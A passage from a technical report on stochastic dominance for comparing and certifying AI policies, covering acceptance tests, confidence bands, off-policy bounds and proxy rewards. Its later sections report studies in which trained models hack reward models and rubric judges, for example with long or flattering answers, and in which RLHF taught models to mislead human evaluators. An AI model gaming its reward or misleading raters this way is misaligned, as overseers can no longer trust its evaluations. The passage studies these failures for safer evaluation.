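|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

At the worst threshold, 6, the candidate's returns of 2 and 4 receive penalties of 4 and 2, and the other two receive none. The difference is linear between neighbouring returns, so the computer only has to check the sampled returns and the ends of the range. *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2023) provides a solver that does this quickly by sorting the returns.

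The candidate already dominates the current policy in this sample. *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple way to check this by sorting both lists and comparing their running totals. The candidate's totals are 2, 6, 14 and 24, and the current policy's are 0, 6, 12 and 20. But the acceptance test requires a margin at every threshold, so the candidate is rejected for now because of the tie at 6.

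### What acceptance and stopping guarantee

The margin makes repeated updates safer than a tolerance would. If sampling error is at most ε/4, each accepted update reduces the average shortfall by at least ε/4 at every threshold between a and b. These reductions add up, so at most 4C/ε updates can be accepted, where C is the largest possible average shortfall. However, for returns between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the proof's constants require more than 400,000 episodes from each policy at every step.

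Cen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm ends at a solution that no alternative beats by more than ε at every threshold in the range. The proof assumes that each outcome is a concave function of the trained parameters, and that these parameters do not affect how likely each case is to be sampled. These assumptions can hold in portfolio choice, but in reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes the probability of each episode. The acceptance test remains valid there, but failing to find an acceptable update no longer proves that none exists.

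The value of a must be above the lowest possible return, because below that return both shortfalls are zero and the gap could never be negative. But the test then ignores some bad outcomes. Suppose the current policy returns −1 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, while a candidate returns −10 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise. With thresholds from 0 to 1, the gap is −0.1 and the candidate passes for any ε up to 0.2. Yet the candidate does not dominate the current policy, because its average shortfall below −1 is 0.09 and the current policy's is zero.

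At the other end, if b is at least as high as every possible return, the shortfall at b is b minus the mean. A candidate then passes only if its measured mean is at least ε/2 higher. The test would reject replacing an even chance of 0 or 10 with a certain 5, although this improves the distribution in the second-order sense. To accept such changes, an implementer has to set b below 10. Readers therefore need both limits to judge a claim of dominance.

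Cen and colleagues suggest saving computation by drawing the reference's returns from earlier iterations instead of keeping a frozen copy of the policy. A candidate could then pass by dominating a mixture of older, weaker policies without dominating the latest one. Developers who need a guarantee that each update dominates the latest policy should keep the frozen copy.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the episodes used for testing. At every gradient step, the algorithm runs a candidate that has not yet passed the test and may be worse than the current policy. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the episodes involve patients or customers, those people bear the risk of every rejected update.

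### Results

Cen and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent walks beside a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction. Reaching the goal earns 1, falling earns −1, and later rewards are discounted. They tuned the randomness and the discount so that a short, risky route and a safe detour had similar average returns. The dominance method had an average return of 0.484, and REINFORCE, which maximises the mean, had 0.479. But the dominance method had smaller average shortfalls across the thresholds and its policy fell less often.

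This suggests second-order dominance over REINFORCE's policy, though only in one small environment designed to show the difference. First-order dominance is unlikely because the detour takes longer, which lowers the discounted return for reaching the goal.

They also trained image classifiers, treating a lower error on each image as a better outcome, and compared the results with ordinary training over 30 random seeds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the dominance method had an average loss of 0.293 and an accuracy of 91.2%, compared with 0.339 and 91.4% for ordinary training. Its losses also varied less, with an average distance from the median of 0.292 against 0.337. On the easier handwritten digits of MNIST, the two methods had nearly the same loss (0.0283 and 0.0289) and accuracy (99.16% and 99.17%). The dominance method therefore lost little accuracy, but these experiments compare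 final models and don't test whether each accepted update dominated the one before.

### Several objectives at once

Many systems have more than one return per episode, such as one for speed and one for safety. Earlier work, reviewed in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), used first-order dominance to decide which policies belong in a set of solutions. *Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) instead uses dominance to improve a single policy. The "first-order" in its title refers to gradient methods, and the dominance can be of any order.

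Their algorithm, Orthant Dominance Policy Optimization (ORDO), extends the cumulative distribution function to several objectives. For two objectives, F(s, t) is the probability that the first return is at most s and the second is at most t. In the first order, the candidate dominates if its F is no higher than the current policy's at every pair of thresholds. Higher orders compare integrals of F. In the second order, the quantity compared is the average of

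max(s − first return, 0) × max(t − second return, 0)

ORDO minimises the largest amount, over all combinations of thresholds, by which the candidate's value exceeds the current policy's. Cen and colleagues use the same kind of worst-case gap for one objective. The developer does not have to choose weights for combining the objectives.

The max terms have a kink where the return equals the threshold, so a small change in a return can abruptly change the gradient. Kaya and colleagues replace them with smooth approximations and report that this makes training more stable. They also prove that, under regularity conditions, ORDO reaches a policy that no other policy in the class can improve on by more than ε, as measured by the gap.

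This form of dominance protects against bad results on all objectives at once, but not every evaluator would accept its verdict. Consider two delivery policies:

| | On time, intact | On time, damaged | Late, intact | Late, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Policy Q | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Policies P and Q each deliver on time half the time and deliver intact goods half the time. P dominates Q under this definition because its deliveries are never both late and damaged. But a customer who needs the goods both intact and on time gets them half the time from Q and never from P. If success requires several things together, the developer should define a single return for that combination and test it as well.

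### Why the search can stop early

A policy that no other policy dominates can still be far from the best. Suppose a learner starts with a policy whose return is always 5 and has two alternatives to it.

| Policy | Returns | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Always 5 | 5 |
| Small improvement | Always 6 | 6 |
| Large improvement | 5 with probability 0.1, 100 otherwise | 90.5 |

Both alternatives dominate the starting policy. But if the learner accepts the small improvement first, it can no longer accept the large one, because the large one sometimes returns 5. Mixing in the large improvement gradually doesn't help, because even a very rare return of 5 breaks dominance over a policy that always returns 6. The search stops with a mean of 6, which is one point above that of the starting policy and 84.5 below that of the large improvement.

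A fixed benchmark avoids this problem. If the learner maximises the mean among policies that dominate the starting policy, it chooses the large improvement. However, users who are used to a guaranteed 6 may sometimes get 5 again.

Relaxing the requirement also helps in some cases. The table compares the change blocked above with one that loses some high returns. The last column gives the smallest tolerance γ, as Müller and Wiesel define it, that would allow each change.

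| Change | First-order | Second-order | Smallest γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| From always 6 to 5 (10%) or 100 (90%) | Rejected | Rejected | 0.0012 |
| From 0 or 10 with equal probability to always 9 | Rejected | Accepted | 0.11 |

Second-order dominance allows the second change because every risk-averse evaluator prefers a certain 9, even though a return of 10 becomes impossible. It does not allow the first change, because the worst tenth of episodes would average 5 instead of 6. A learner using second-order dominance can accept lower best-case returns in exchange for less variation, so it may even move towards policies with a guaranteed return. Such policies block later updates, as happened with the first change.

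A small γ solves the first case. The change loses an average of 0.1 across the quantiles where it is worse and gains 84.6 where it is better. Anyone who values a point of return in one part of the scale at no more than 846 times its value in another would accept the change. The same γ works for gradual mixing, because the loss and the gain shrink in proportion. Tolerated losses can add up over many updates, so the learner should also compare each candidate with the original policy.

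The limits on the thresholds can unintentionally have a similar effect. In the first case, if the lowest threshold, a, were 7, the average shortfall there would fall from 1 to 0.2, and Cen and colleagues' test would accept the change for a small enough ε. A developer who raises a so that training can progress again has relaxed the requirement and should say so when reporting the results.

The search can stop even though a dominating policy exists, if only a large change would reach it. Suppose a robot turns right at two junctions and always gets a return of 5. Turning left at both would return 10, but one left and one right would return 0. If the robot turns left with the same independent probability q at each junction, it returns 0 with probability 2q(1 − q). Every q strictly between 0 and 1 therefore fails both orders of dominance, although q = 1 dominates the current policy. Near q = 0,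 the gradient step penalises the zero returns and moves the policy back towards always turning right. Adding a tolerance does not help with small steps, because they also lower the mean.

Developers can get around this by training candidates however they like, such as by maximising the mean from several starting points, and only then testing each one against the reference. They could start the junction robot's training from a policy that usually turns left, and the resulting policy would pass the test.

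Martin and colleagues avoid stopping by using second-order dominance only to choose between actions with equal average returns. If none of these actions dominates the others, their agent picks one at random. This keeps the agent exploring, but its policy might not dominate any reference policy. If the search stalls, a developer who has to guarantee dominance is safer keeping the current policy. The developer can then find the thresholds at which the best rejected candidate failed the dominance test, and decide whether losses there are serious enough to justify giving up the candidate's gains.

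## Certifying dominance from evaluation data

Luck can make one policy's sampled returns dominate another's. If two policies have the same continuous distribution of returns and each runs ten episodes, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the first policy's sample dominates the second's. A developer who wants to claim dominance therefore has to allow for sampling error at every threshold:

1. Freeze both policies, including their instructions and sampling settings, and freeze the method of scoring.
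2. Draw fresh, independent samples from each policy, using prompts or episodes that played no part in training or in choosing the policy.
3. Estimate each policy's cumulative distribution and put a confidence band around it.
4. Claim dominance if the top of the new policy's band is below the bottom of the reference's band at every threshold.

The bands can come from the bound that gave the margins of error for groups of users. It is a version of the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality that Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, attribute to Massart. Both bands have to hold at once, so each needs a confidence level above 95%. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses √0.95, or about 97.5%. With 10,000 samples per policy, the margin of error is

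√[log(2/0.025) / 20,000] = 0.0148

Each band therefore extends about 1.5 percentage points above and below its estimate, and the estimated curves must be about 3 points apart at every threshold. With ten times as many samples, the required gap would be about 0.9 points. Only the top of one band and the bottom of the other matter, so the developer can use one-sided bounds, as *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) does in its test of dominance. With 10,000 samples, the required gap is then 2.7 points.

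All these figures assume a fixed sample size. A developer who checks the results every day and stops as soon as the bands separate has more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming dominance. *Betting on Bets* (2026) instead compares bands that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the developer can stop at any time, but these bands are wider at any given sample size.

### A more sensitive test

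The bands have the same width everywhere, although an estimate near 0% or 100% is much more precise than one near 50%. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) studies a test that accounts for this difference in precision. At each threshold, the test divides the gap between the estimated curves by its standard error. The developer claims dominance with roughly 95% confidence if the smallest of these ratios is above 1.645.

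The table applies this to ratings from 1 to 5, with 10,000 independent ratings for each policy. Every rating is at most 5, so only four thresholds need to be checked.

| Share of ratings at or below | Reference | New policy | Gap (points) | Gap needed for this test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 12% | 9% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 30% | 26% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 70% | 68% | 2.0 | 1.1 |

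The new policy passes at all four thresholds, but the confidence bands would still overlap at 1 and 4. The test needs no correction for checking several thresholds, because the policy must pass at every one. If dominance fails at one threshold, the policy has only about a 5% chance of passing there. The test relies on a large-sample approximation, and the standard errors assume independent samples. If both policies answer the same prompts, the developer should calculate the standard error from the paired differences.

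Davidson and Duclos take non-dominance as the null hypothesis, so the data must reject it before we can conclude that a policy dominates. Most earlier tests used dominance as the null hypothesis. A policy can pass those earlier tests simply because the sample is small, so finding no significant violation of dominance supports a much weaker claim than rejecting non-dominance does.

### Where the curves meet

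Both cumulative distributions approach 0 at very low thresholds and 1 at very high ones, so the gap between them shrinks to nothing at each end. With 10,000 samples per policy, the two-sided bands can't separate at a threshold unless at least 3% of the reference's returns fall below it, even if none of the new policy's returns do, so they can't show an improvement in the extreme tail.

The more sensitive test can establish dominance further into the tail, but not at the most extreme thresholds. If the reference's lowest sampled return is below all of the new policy's, the estimated gap at that threshold is 1/n and its standard error is almost exactly 1/n, so their ratio is about 1 however large the sample is. Davidson and Duclos conclude that nobody can establish dominance over the full range of a continuous score. Ratings can avoid this problem because many outcomes may share the lowest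 value.

Ties in the middle of the range cause the same difficulty, as they did for candidate B with bounds learned from logs. More data would show that the tied probabilities are close but could never show that B's is lower.

Developers can still measure the rate of rare disasters by counting them. If a policy's disaster rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no disaster in 3,000 independent cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. About 3,000 cases without a disaster are therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If one disaster occurs, the developer needs about 4,700 cases in total, and should have planned for that before testing. Even a policy with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a disaster.

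Comparing two disaster rates requires a bound on each. Suppose the reference causes ten disasters in 10,000 cases and the new policy causes none in the same number. With joint 95% confidence, the reference's rate is at least 0.048% and the new policy's is at most 0.037%. These bounds show a reduction in disasters that the confidence bands would be too wide to detect.

### Weaker claims that data can support

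One remedy is to allow a tolerance. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) states that no valid procedure can establish exact dominance, and proposes testing whether dominance holds approximately, allowing for a small contamination. For example, a developer could let the new policy's cumulative distribution exceed the reference's by up to a stated amount at any threshold. With 10,000 samples and two-sided bands, an update that changed nothing would typically need a tolerance of more than 3 percentage points to pass. But that tolerance would also allow the disaster rate to rise from 0.1% to 3%, so the disaster rate needs a separate limit.

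*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) measures violations by their size instead. It squares the differences between the two quantile functions and calculates what share of the total comes from quantiles where the supposedly better model is worse. Candidate A falls short of the reference by 2 in one row and exceeds it by 2, 2, 2 and 1 in the others, so its share is 4/17, or 0.24. The developer picks a maximum share in advance and tests whether the true share is below it.

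Nitsure and colleagues also rank models by "relative" dominance, which doesn't require choosing a maximum ratio. For two models, this is equivalent to allowing a ratio of up to one half. Candidate A would therefore relatively dominate the reference, even though A's lowest return is worse. The dominance rankings can still reflect risks that win rates don't. The language model Flan-T5 ranked sixth by average win rate but close to last by dominance, because it did poorly in the lower tail.

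Davidson and Duclos recommend restricting the range of thresholds. As with the limits in Cen and colleagues' test, failures below the lowest threshold may then become more severe, although they can't become more common overall. The developer should set the lowest threshold where differences in severity stop mattering. Davidson and Duclos also describe how to find the widest range over which the data establish dominance, but that range depends on the sample size, so it doesn't show where differences in severity stop mattering.

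A third option is to compare the policies only at a few quantiles chosen in advance. Suppose the developer cares about the 1% quantile and has 10,000 returns from each policy. By the binomial distribution, the new policy's 81st lowest return is a lower bound on its true 1% quantile, with 97.5% confidence. The reference policy's 121st lowest return is an upper bound on the reference's true 1% quantile, with the same confidence. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the new policy's 1% quantile is no lower than the reference's. This claim covers only that quantile, so the worst 0.1% of returns could still be lower under the new policy.

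### Using another policy's logs

Sometimes testing the new policy directly is too dangerous, and the developer has only the reference's logs. The earlier methods for logged data build a guarantee into training, whereas here the new policy is already fixed and the logs serve to evaluate it. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate its entire return distribution by reweighting the logged episodes:

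F(t) = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of all logged episodes with a return of at most t

An episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the logging policy. Suppose the logging policy chooses action 1 80% of the time and action 2 20% of the time, and the new policy reverses these percentages. Episodes with action 1 have weight 0.25, and those with action 2 have weight 4. If ten logged episodes include one bad outcome after each action, the logging policy's estimated rate of bad outcomes is 20%, while the new policy's is (0.25 + 4)/10, or 42.5%.

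The standard confidence band no longer applies, because the episodes have unequal weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore choose a few thresholds, calculate a confidence interval at each, and extend the bounds to all other returns, which they can do because a cumulative distribution never decreases. A lower bound of 10% at a return of 3, for instance, is also a lower bound at every higher return. The resulting band gives simultaneous bounds on every quantile and on CVaR. To test for dominance, the developer can compare this band with a standard one for the logging policy, whose returns the logs record directly.

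The method requires the logging policy's action probabilities, and the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives an example where the second condition fails. The logs contain only one action, and the new policy always takes another, which returns −1 in one environment and +1 in a second. Both environments produce identical logs, so the new policy's return cannot be determined from them.

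Long episodes are also a problem, because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the logging policy to take each of 20 recorded actions, the episode's weight is about 3,300. A few such episodes can largely determine the estimate. Conditions may also change after the logs are collected. In a simulated recommender system where users' interests drifted, bounds that did not account for the drift failed to contain the true distribution.

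### How much logged data a rare tail needs

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, a paper from October, calculate how many logs are necessary when each episode is a single decision. Their goal is to certify that a policy exceeds a fixed cost budget in at most a share u of cases. In the worst-case family they study, the required number of logs is proportional to

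W × u × log(K/δ) / m²

where W is the largest possible weight, K is the number of candidate policies, δ is the accepted chance of a false certificate, and m is how far the safe policy's true rate lies below u. Doubling W doubles the requirement, and halving m quadruples it. If m is always half of u, the number of logs needed is inversely proportional to u, so a limit of 1% takes ten times as much data as a limit of 10%.

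The test used RouterBench, a dataset for studying routers, which choose the language model that answers each request. The table shows roughly how many logged requests gave a 90% chance of certifying one of 32 routers.

| Requests allowed over budget | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 10 | Largest weight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,800 | 4,400 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 3,600 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 16,700 | 50,300 |

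These figures come from a method that adds up the weights of the requests that went over budget. Adding up the weights of the requests that stayed within budget instead took 26,700 requests rather than 1,900 for the 5% limit at a largest weight of 5, and 300,000 were not enough for the 1% limit. When failures are rare, their weights add up to a small total, which is easier to estimate precisely. Developers who keep only summaries of their logs can still use the first method if they also store the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares for each candidate.

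Low returns are bad, so Chandak and colleagues' estimate already adds up the weights of the bad outcomes in the lower tail. But Bourigault and Bourigault certify one quantile against a fixed budget, while dominance requires comparing the policy with the reference at every threshold. The table therefore understates the data needed for a dominance claim.

### Choosing among many candidates

Developers often test several policies and deploy the best one. That policy may have scored best partly by luck, so a bound designed for a single policy is too optimistic when applied to it. In one of Bourigault and Bourigault's simulations, a rule that did not correct for this issued false certificates about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

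StepCOPS, the method of Shihab and colleagues, deals with this by using separate data to propose and to certify a minimum score for each candidate. It aims to certify that at most 10% of a candidate's scores fall below this floor:

1. Score each candidate on 4,000 prompts, and propose its 7.5% quantile in that sample as its floor.
2. Score each candidate on 2,500 fresh prompts, and count the scores below the floor.
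3. Use the binomial distribution to calculate how likely so low a count would be if at least 10% of all the candidate's scores were below the floor.
4. Certify floors in order of the strength of the evidence, using a procedure called Holm's method that keeps the chance of any false certificate at or below 5%.
5. Deploy the candidate with the highest certified floor, or abstain if no floor reaches a minimum set in advance.

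In one example, a candidate had a proposed floor of 62.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, and 209 of its 2,500 fresh scores were below it. If the floor were too high, at least 250 would be expected, and the chance of a count as low as 209 would be at most 0.0029. The simplest correction for 24 candidates divides 5% by 24, which gives a limit of 0.0021, so this candidate would fail. Holm's method relaxes the limit after each success. Nine candidates had already passed, so the limit was 5% divided by the remaining 15, or 0.0033, and this candidate passed. It had the highest certified floor and was chosen for deployment.

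Shihab and colleagues tested 24 configurations, combining six open language models with two system prompts and two sampling settings. The prompts came from 11 benchmarks on safety, toxicity, truthfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate refusal. Three other language models judged each response, and its score was their median rating minus a penalty for disagreement. The table gives averages over 500 trials. The researchers estimated the true quantiles from a separate set of 30,000 prompts.

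| Method | Mean score | 10% quantile | Certified floor | Trials with no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 82.4 | 49.6 | None | 0% |
| Bounds for every candidate | 78.0 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 0% |
| Proposed floors, simple correction | 78.1 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 5.6% |
| StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 2.4% |
| Best possible 10% quantile | 77.9 | 65.7 | None | 0% |

Compared with selecting by the mean, StepCOPS raised the 10% quantile by 15.5 points and lowered the mean by 3.8 points. The selected policy's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, consistent with the 95% guarantee. StepCOPS abstained in 2.4% of trials, but with only 500 certification prompts it abstained in 18.4%, and the average floor fell to 55.1.

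The guarantee requires independent test cases. In a separate simulated-robot test of the version that bounds every candidate, the bounds held 95.7% of the time when each case was a whole episode. The rate fell to as low as 83.9% when the cases were consecutive pieces of the same episodes.

### What StepCOPS leaves uncertified

Even if the reference policy is among the candidates, the winner can be worse than the reference. If StepCOPS certifies a floor for the reference, it guarantees only that the winner's 10% quantile is at least as high as that floor, which may be well below the reference's true quantile. For example, the reference might have a true quantile of 66 and a certified floor of 61, while a new policy has a true quantile of 64 and a certified floor of 62. StepCOPS would choose the new policy, although its 10% quantile is 2 points lower.

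To rule this out, the developer needs an upper bound on the reference's quantile, as in the comparison of the 81st and 121st lowest returns. Even then, the result would cover only the 10% quantile.

The certificate also applies only to these judges' scores on this mixture of prompts. When Shihab and colleagues reworded refusals without changing their meaning, one judge's score changed by more than 20 points in 19.6% of cases. Combining three judges reduced this to 8.9%. The researchers state that the guarantee doesn't extend to human preferences or actual harm, because a certified score can still be a poor measure of a response's quality.

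## When the measured reward is wrong

A policy can dominate the reference on the measured reward and still be worse at every quantile of the reward people care about. Suppose a reward model accurately scores half of the reference's responses 1 and the other half 2. Training then produces a policy whose responses all score 3 but have a true value of 0.

| | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
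| Reference | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Learned policy | Always 3 | Always 0 |

More test data would not reveal the problem, because sampling error did not cause it. A million responses would only make the developer more certain that the learned policy dominates the reference policy on the proxy reward.

Medical researchers call a similar failure the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac deaths. Regulators approved the drug on that basis, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

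### When dominance carries over

Dominance on the proxy reward guarantees dominance on the true reward if the true reward is a non-decreasing function g of the proxy. For any non-decreasing utility u, u(g(proxy)) is also non-decreasing in the proxy, so its average is at least as high under the dominating policy as under the reference. The developer doesn't need to know g. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. But g must be the same for all responses being compared. If the constant varies between prompts, dominance on proxy rewards pooled across prompts can fail to carry over to the true reward.

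Comparisons of averages are less robust. Suppose the true reward is the square root of the proxy. A policy that scores 0 or 10 with equal probability has a higher average proxy reward than one that always scores 4, but its average true reward is lower, at 1.58 compared with 2. Second-order dominance is certain to carry over only if g is also concave. If the true reward is the square of the proxy, a policy that always scores 5 second-order dominates the one that scores 0 or 10, but its average true reward is 25 compared with 50.

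Dominance also carries over approximately if the proxy is never wrong by more than some amount e. Changing every outcome by at most e changes each quantile by at most e, so for every p

Q_true,new(p) ≥ Q_proxy,new(p) − e ≥ Q_proxy,ref(p) − e ≥ Q_true,ref(p) − 2e

If the proxy reward is always within e of the true reward, dominance on the proxy guarantees that the learned policy's true reward dominates the reference's true reward minus 2e. The full 2e loss can occur, for example if both policies always score 5 on the proxy but the reference's responses are worth 5 + e and the learned policy's are worth 5 − e. To guarantee dominance on the true reward, the developer can require each quantile of the learned policy's proxy reward to exceed the reference's by at least 2e.

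When a return sums many rewards, their errors can add up. If each step's reward can be wrong by e, a 20-step return can be wrong by 20e. Occasional larger errors also weaken the guarantee. If the error exceeds e in at most a share q of each policy's outcomes, the learned policy's chance of a true reward at or below t − 2e is at most 2q higher than the reference policy's chance of one at or below t. With q at 1%, if the reference policy has a 0.1% chance of disaster, the learned policy's chance could be as high as 2.1%. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases the proxy can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so a useful e may not exist.

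However large the proxy's errors, a policy that dominates the reference on the proxy reward also dominates it on the true reward, provided that the distribution of true reward at each proxy score is the same under both policies and improves, in the sense of first-order dominance, as the score rises. To prove this, let h(s) be the probability that the true reward exceeds some threshold when the proxy score is s. A policy's probability of exceeding the threshold is its average of h(score). Since h is non-decreasing and the same for both policies, the policy that dominates on the proxy has an average at least as high. This holds at every threshold, so that policy also dominates on the true reward.

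*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates a slightly weaker condition from research on medical trials. The condition allows true outcomes at each score to differ between the two policies, as long as they are no worse under the new one.

Random error can violate this equal-score condition even if it averages zero. A judge's errors can make an option with a higher average dominate, just as Tarsney's background uncertainty can. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) proves that whenever one option has a higher mean, some independent noise makes it dominate. Candidate A from the first section does not dominate the reference, but its scores dominate the reference's if the judge adds independent errors with a standard deviation of about 7 and a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a bell curve. Dominance on a noisy, unbiased score therefore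 guarantees only that the true average is no lower.

### How training breaks the equal-score condition

In this example, people rate each response good or bad:

| Proxy score | Share of reference's responses | Share of learned policy's | Reference's rated good | Learned policy's rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 80% | 45% |

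The learned policy dominates the reference on the proxy, but only 49% of its responses are good, compared with 54% of the reference's. If its responses with a score of 3 were good as often as the reference's responses with that score, 70% of its responses would be good.

Training favours anything that raises the score, so a trained policy can score as well as the reference with worse answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, where the bias includes a preference for long or flattering answers. The reference might reach a score of 3 mostly with good answers, while the trained policy reaches it with long, flattering ones.

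Selecting among the reference's own responses doesn't have this effect. A system that keeps the best of N responses chooses only by score, so the responses it keeps at each score are a random sample of the reference's responses with that score. The same is true of the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which training only approximates. Both can still fail if quality stops rising with the score, for example because the few highest scores come mostly from errors in the reward model.

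A developer can check the condition directly:

1. Sample responses from both policies to the same prompts, and score them.
2. Group the responses by score.
3. Ask people to rate responses from both policies in each group, without telling them the source or the score.
4. Look for groups where the learned policy's ratings are lower, and for scores above which ratings stop rising.

Large differences can be hard to detect in small samples. If 80% of one policy's responses are good and 70% of the other's are, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 100 responses from each policy, and about 3.5 with 300.

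If the learned policy reaches scores that the reference never does, as in the opening example, the developer can compare the responses that earn those scores with the reference's highest-scoring responses. If the learned policy's responses are at least as good at every quantile, and the condition holds at lower scores, the same proof shows that dominance carries over to the true reward. The comparison fails in the opening example because the learned policy's responses are worth 0 and the reference's are worth 2. A developer with many human ratings can test the ratings for dominance directly instead of using the proxy.

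The raters must be hard to fool. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF increased human approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering setups and by 14.3 points in programming, but barely increased correctness. The evaluators' error rate on programming tasks rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. So even human approval can be a proxy that a policy learns to exploit. Evaluators need more time, better tools or tasks with answers they can verify. Another language model can replace them only if someone checks its scores too.

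### Evidence from over-optimised rewards

Developers saw this problem before language models became common. In 2022 Pan and colleagues hand-wrote proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true reward and trained others to imitate its preferences. As they optimised a policy against the imitations, the true reward first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with methods like DPO.

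The curve can also take other shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of selection at inference time. The true reward could rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. An early improvement therefore does not show that further optimisation is safe.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the amount of preference data limits the improvement. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

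σ √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that stays close to the reference can't select strongly for good responses. A policy that moves further is limited by the comparisons, which carry no information about responses outside the dataset. With p at 0.01, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 raises this second limit by only about 4%. Once K passes the limit set by the data, moving further can raise the proxy reward but not the cap on the true gain.

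Their experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt. The highest true reward grew with the square root of log M, as the theory predicts, and this curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to log M fitted about equally well. Both curves flatten quickly, so a wider margin of dominance on the proxy may bring little additional improvement in true reward.

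Recent evidence also comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks for each response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the model it started from. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. Training had improved the qualities in the rubric at the expense of others, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Checking the rubric more accurately reduced the preference for the original but did not eliminate it.

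*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when training is exploiting the judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same responses. If the training judge were only too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. A rising score from the training judge and a falling one from the stronger judge therefore indicate exploitation. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so agreement between the two does not prove that the responses are good.

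These studies mostly compare averages, but a lower average true reward is enough to rule out dominance on the true reward.

### Why few proxies are safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when optimising a proxy reward could never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

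In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. If the robot can choose at random, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, and only one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen every day averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

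Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If random policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Average returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so small changes to a policy can exploit any difference between the two rankings. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy with a different ranking.

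A hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that expose the flaw. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

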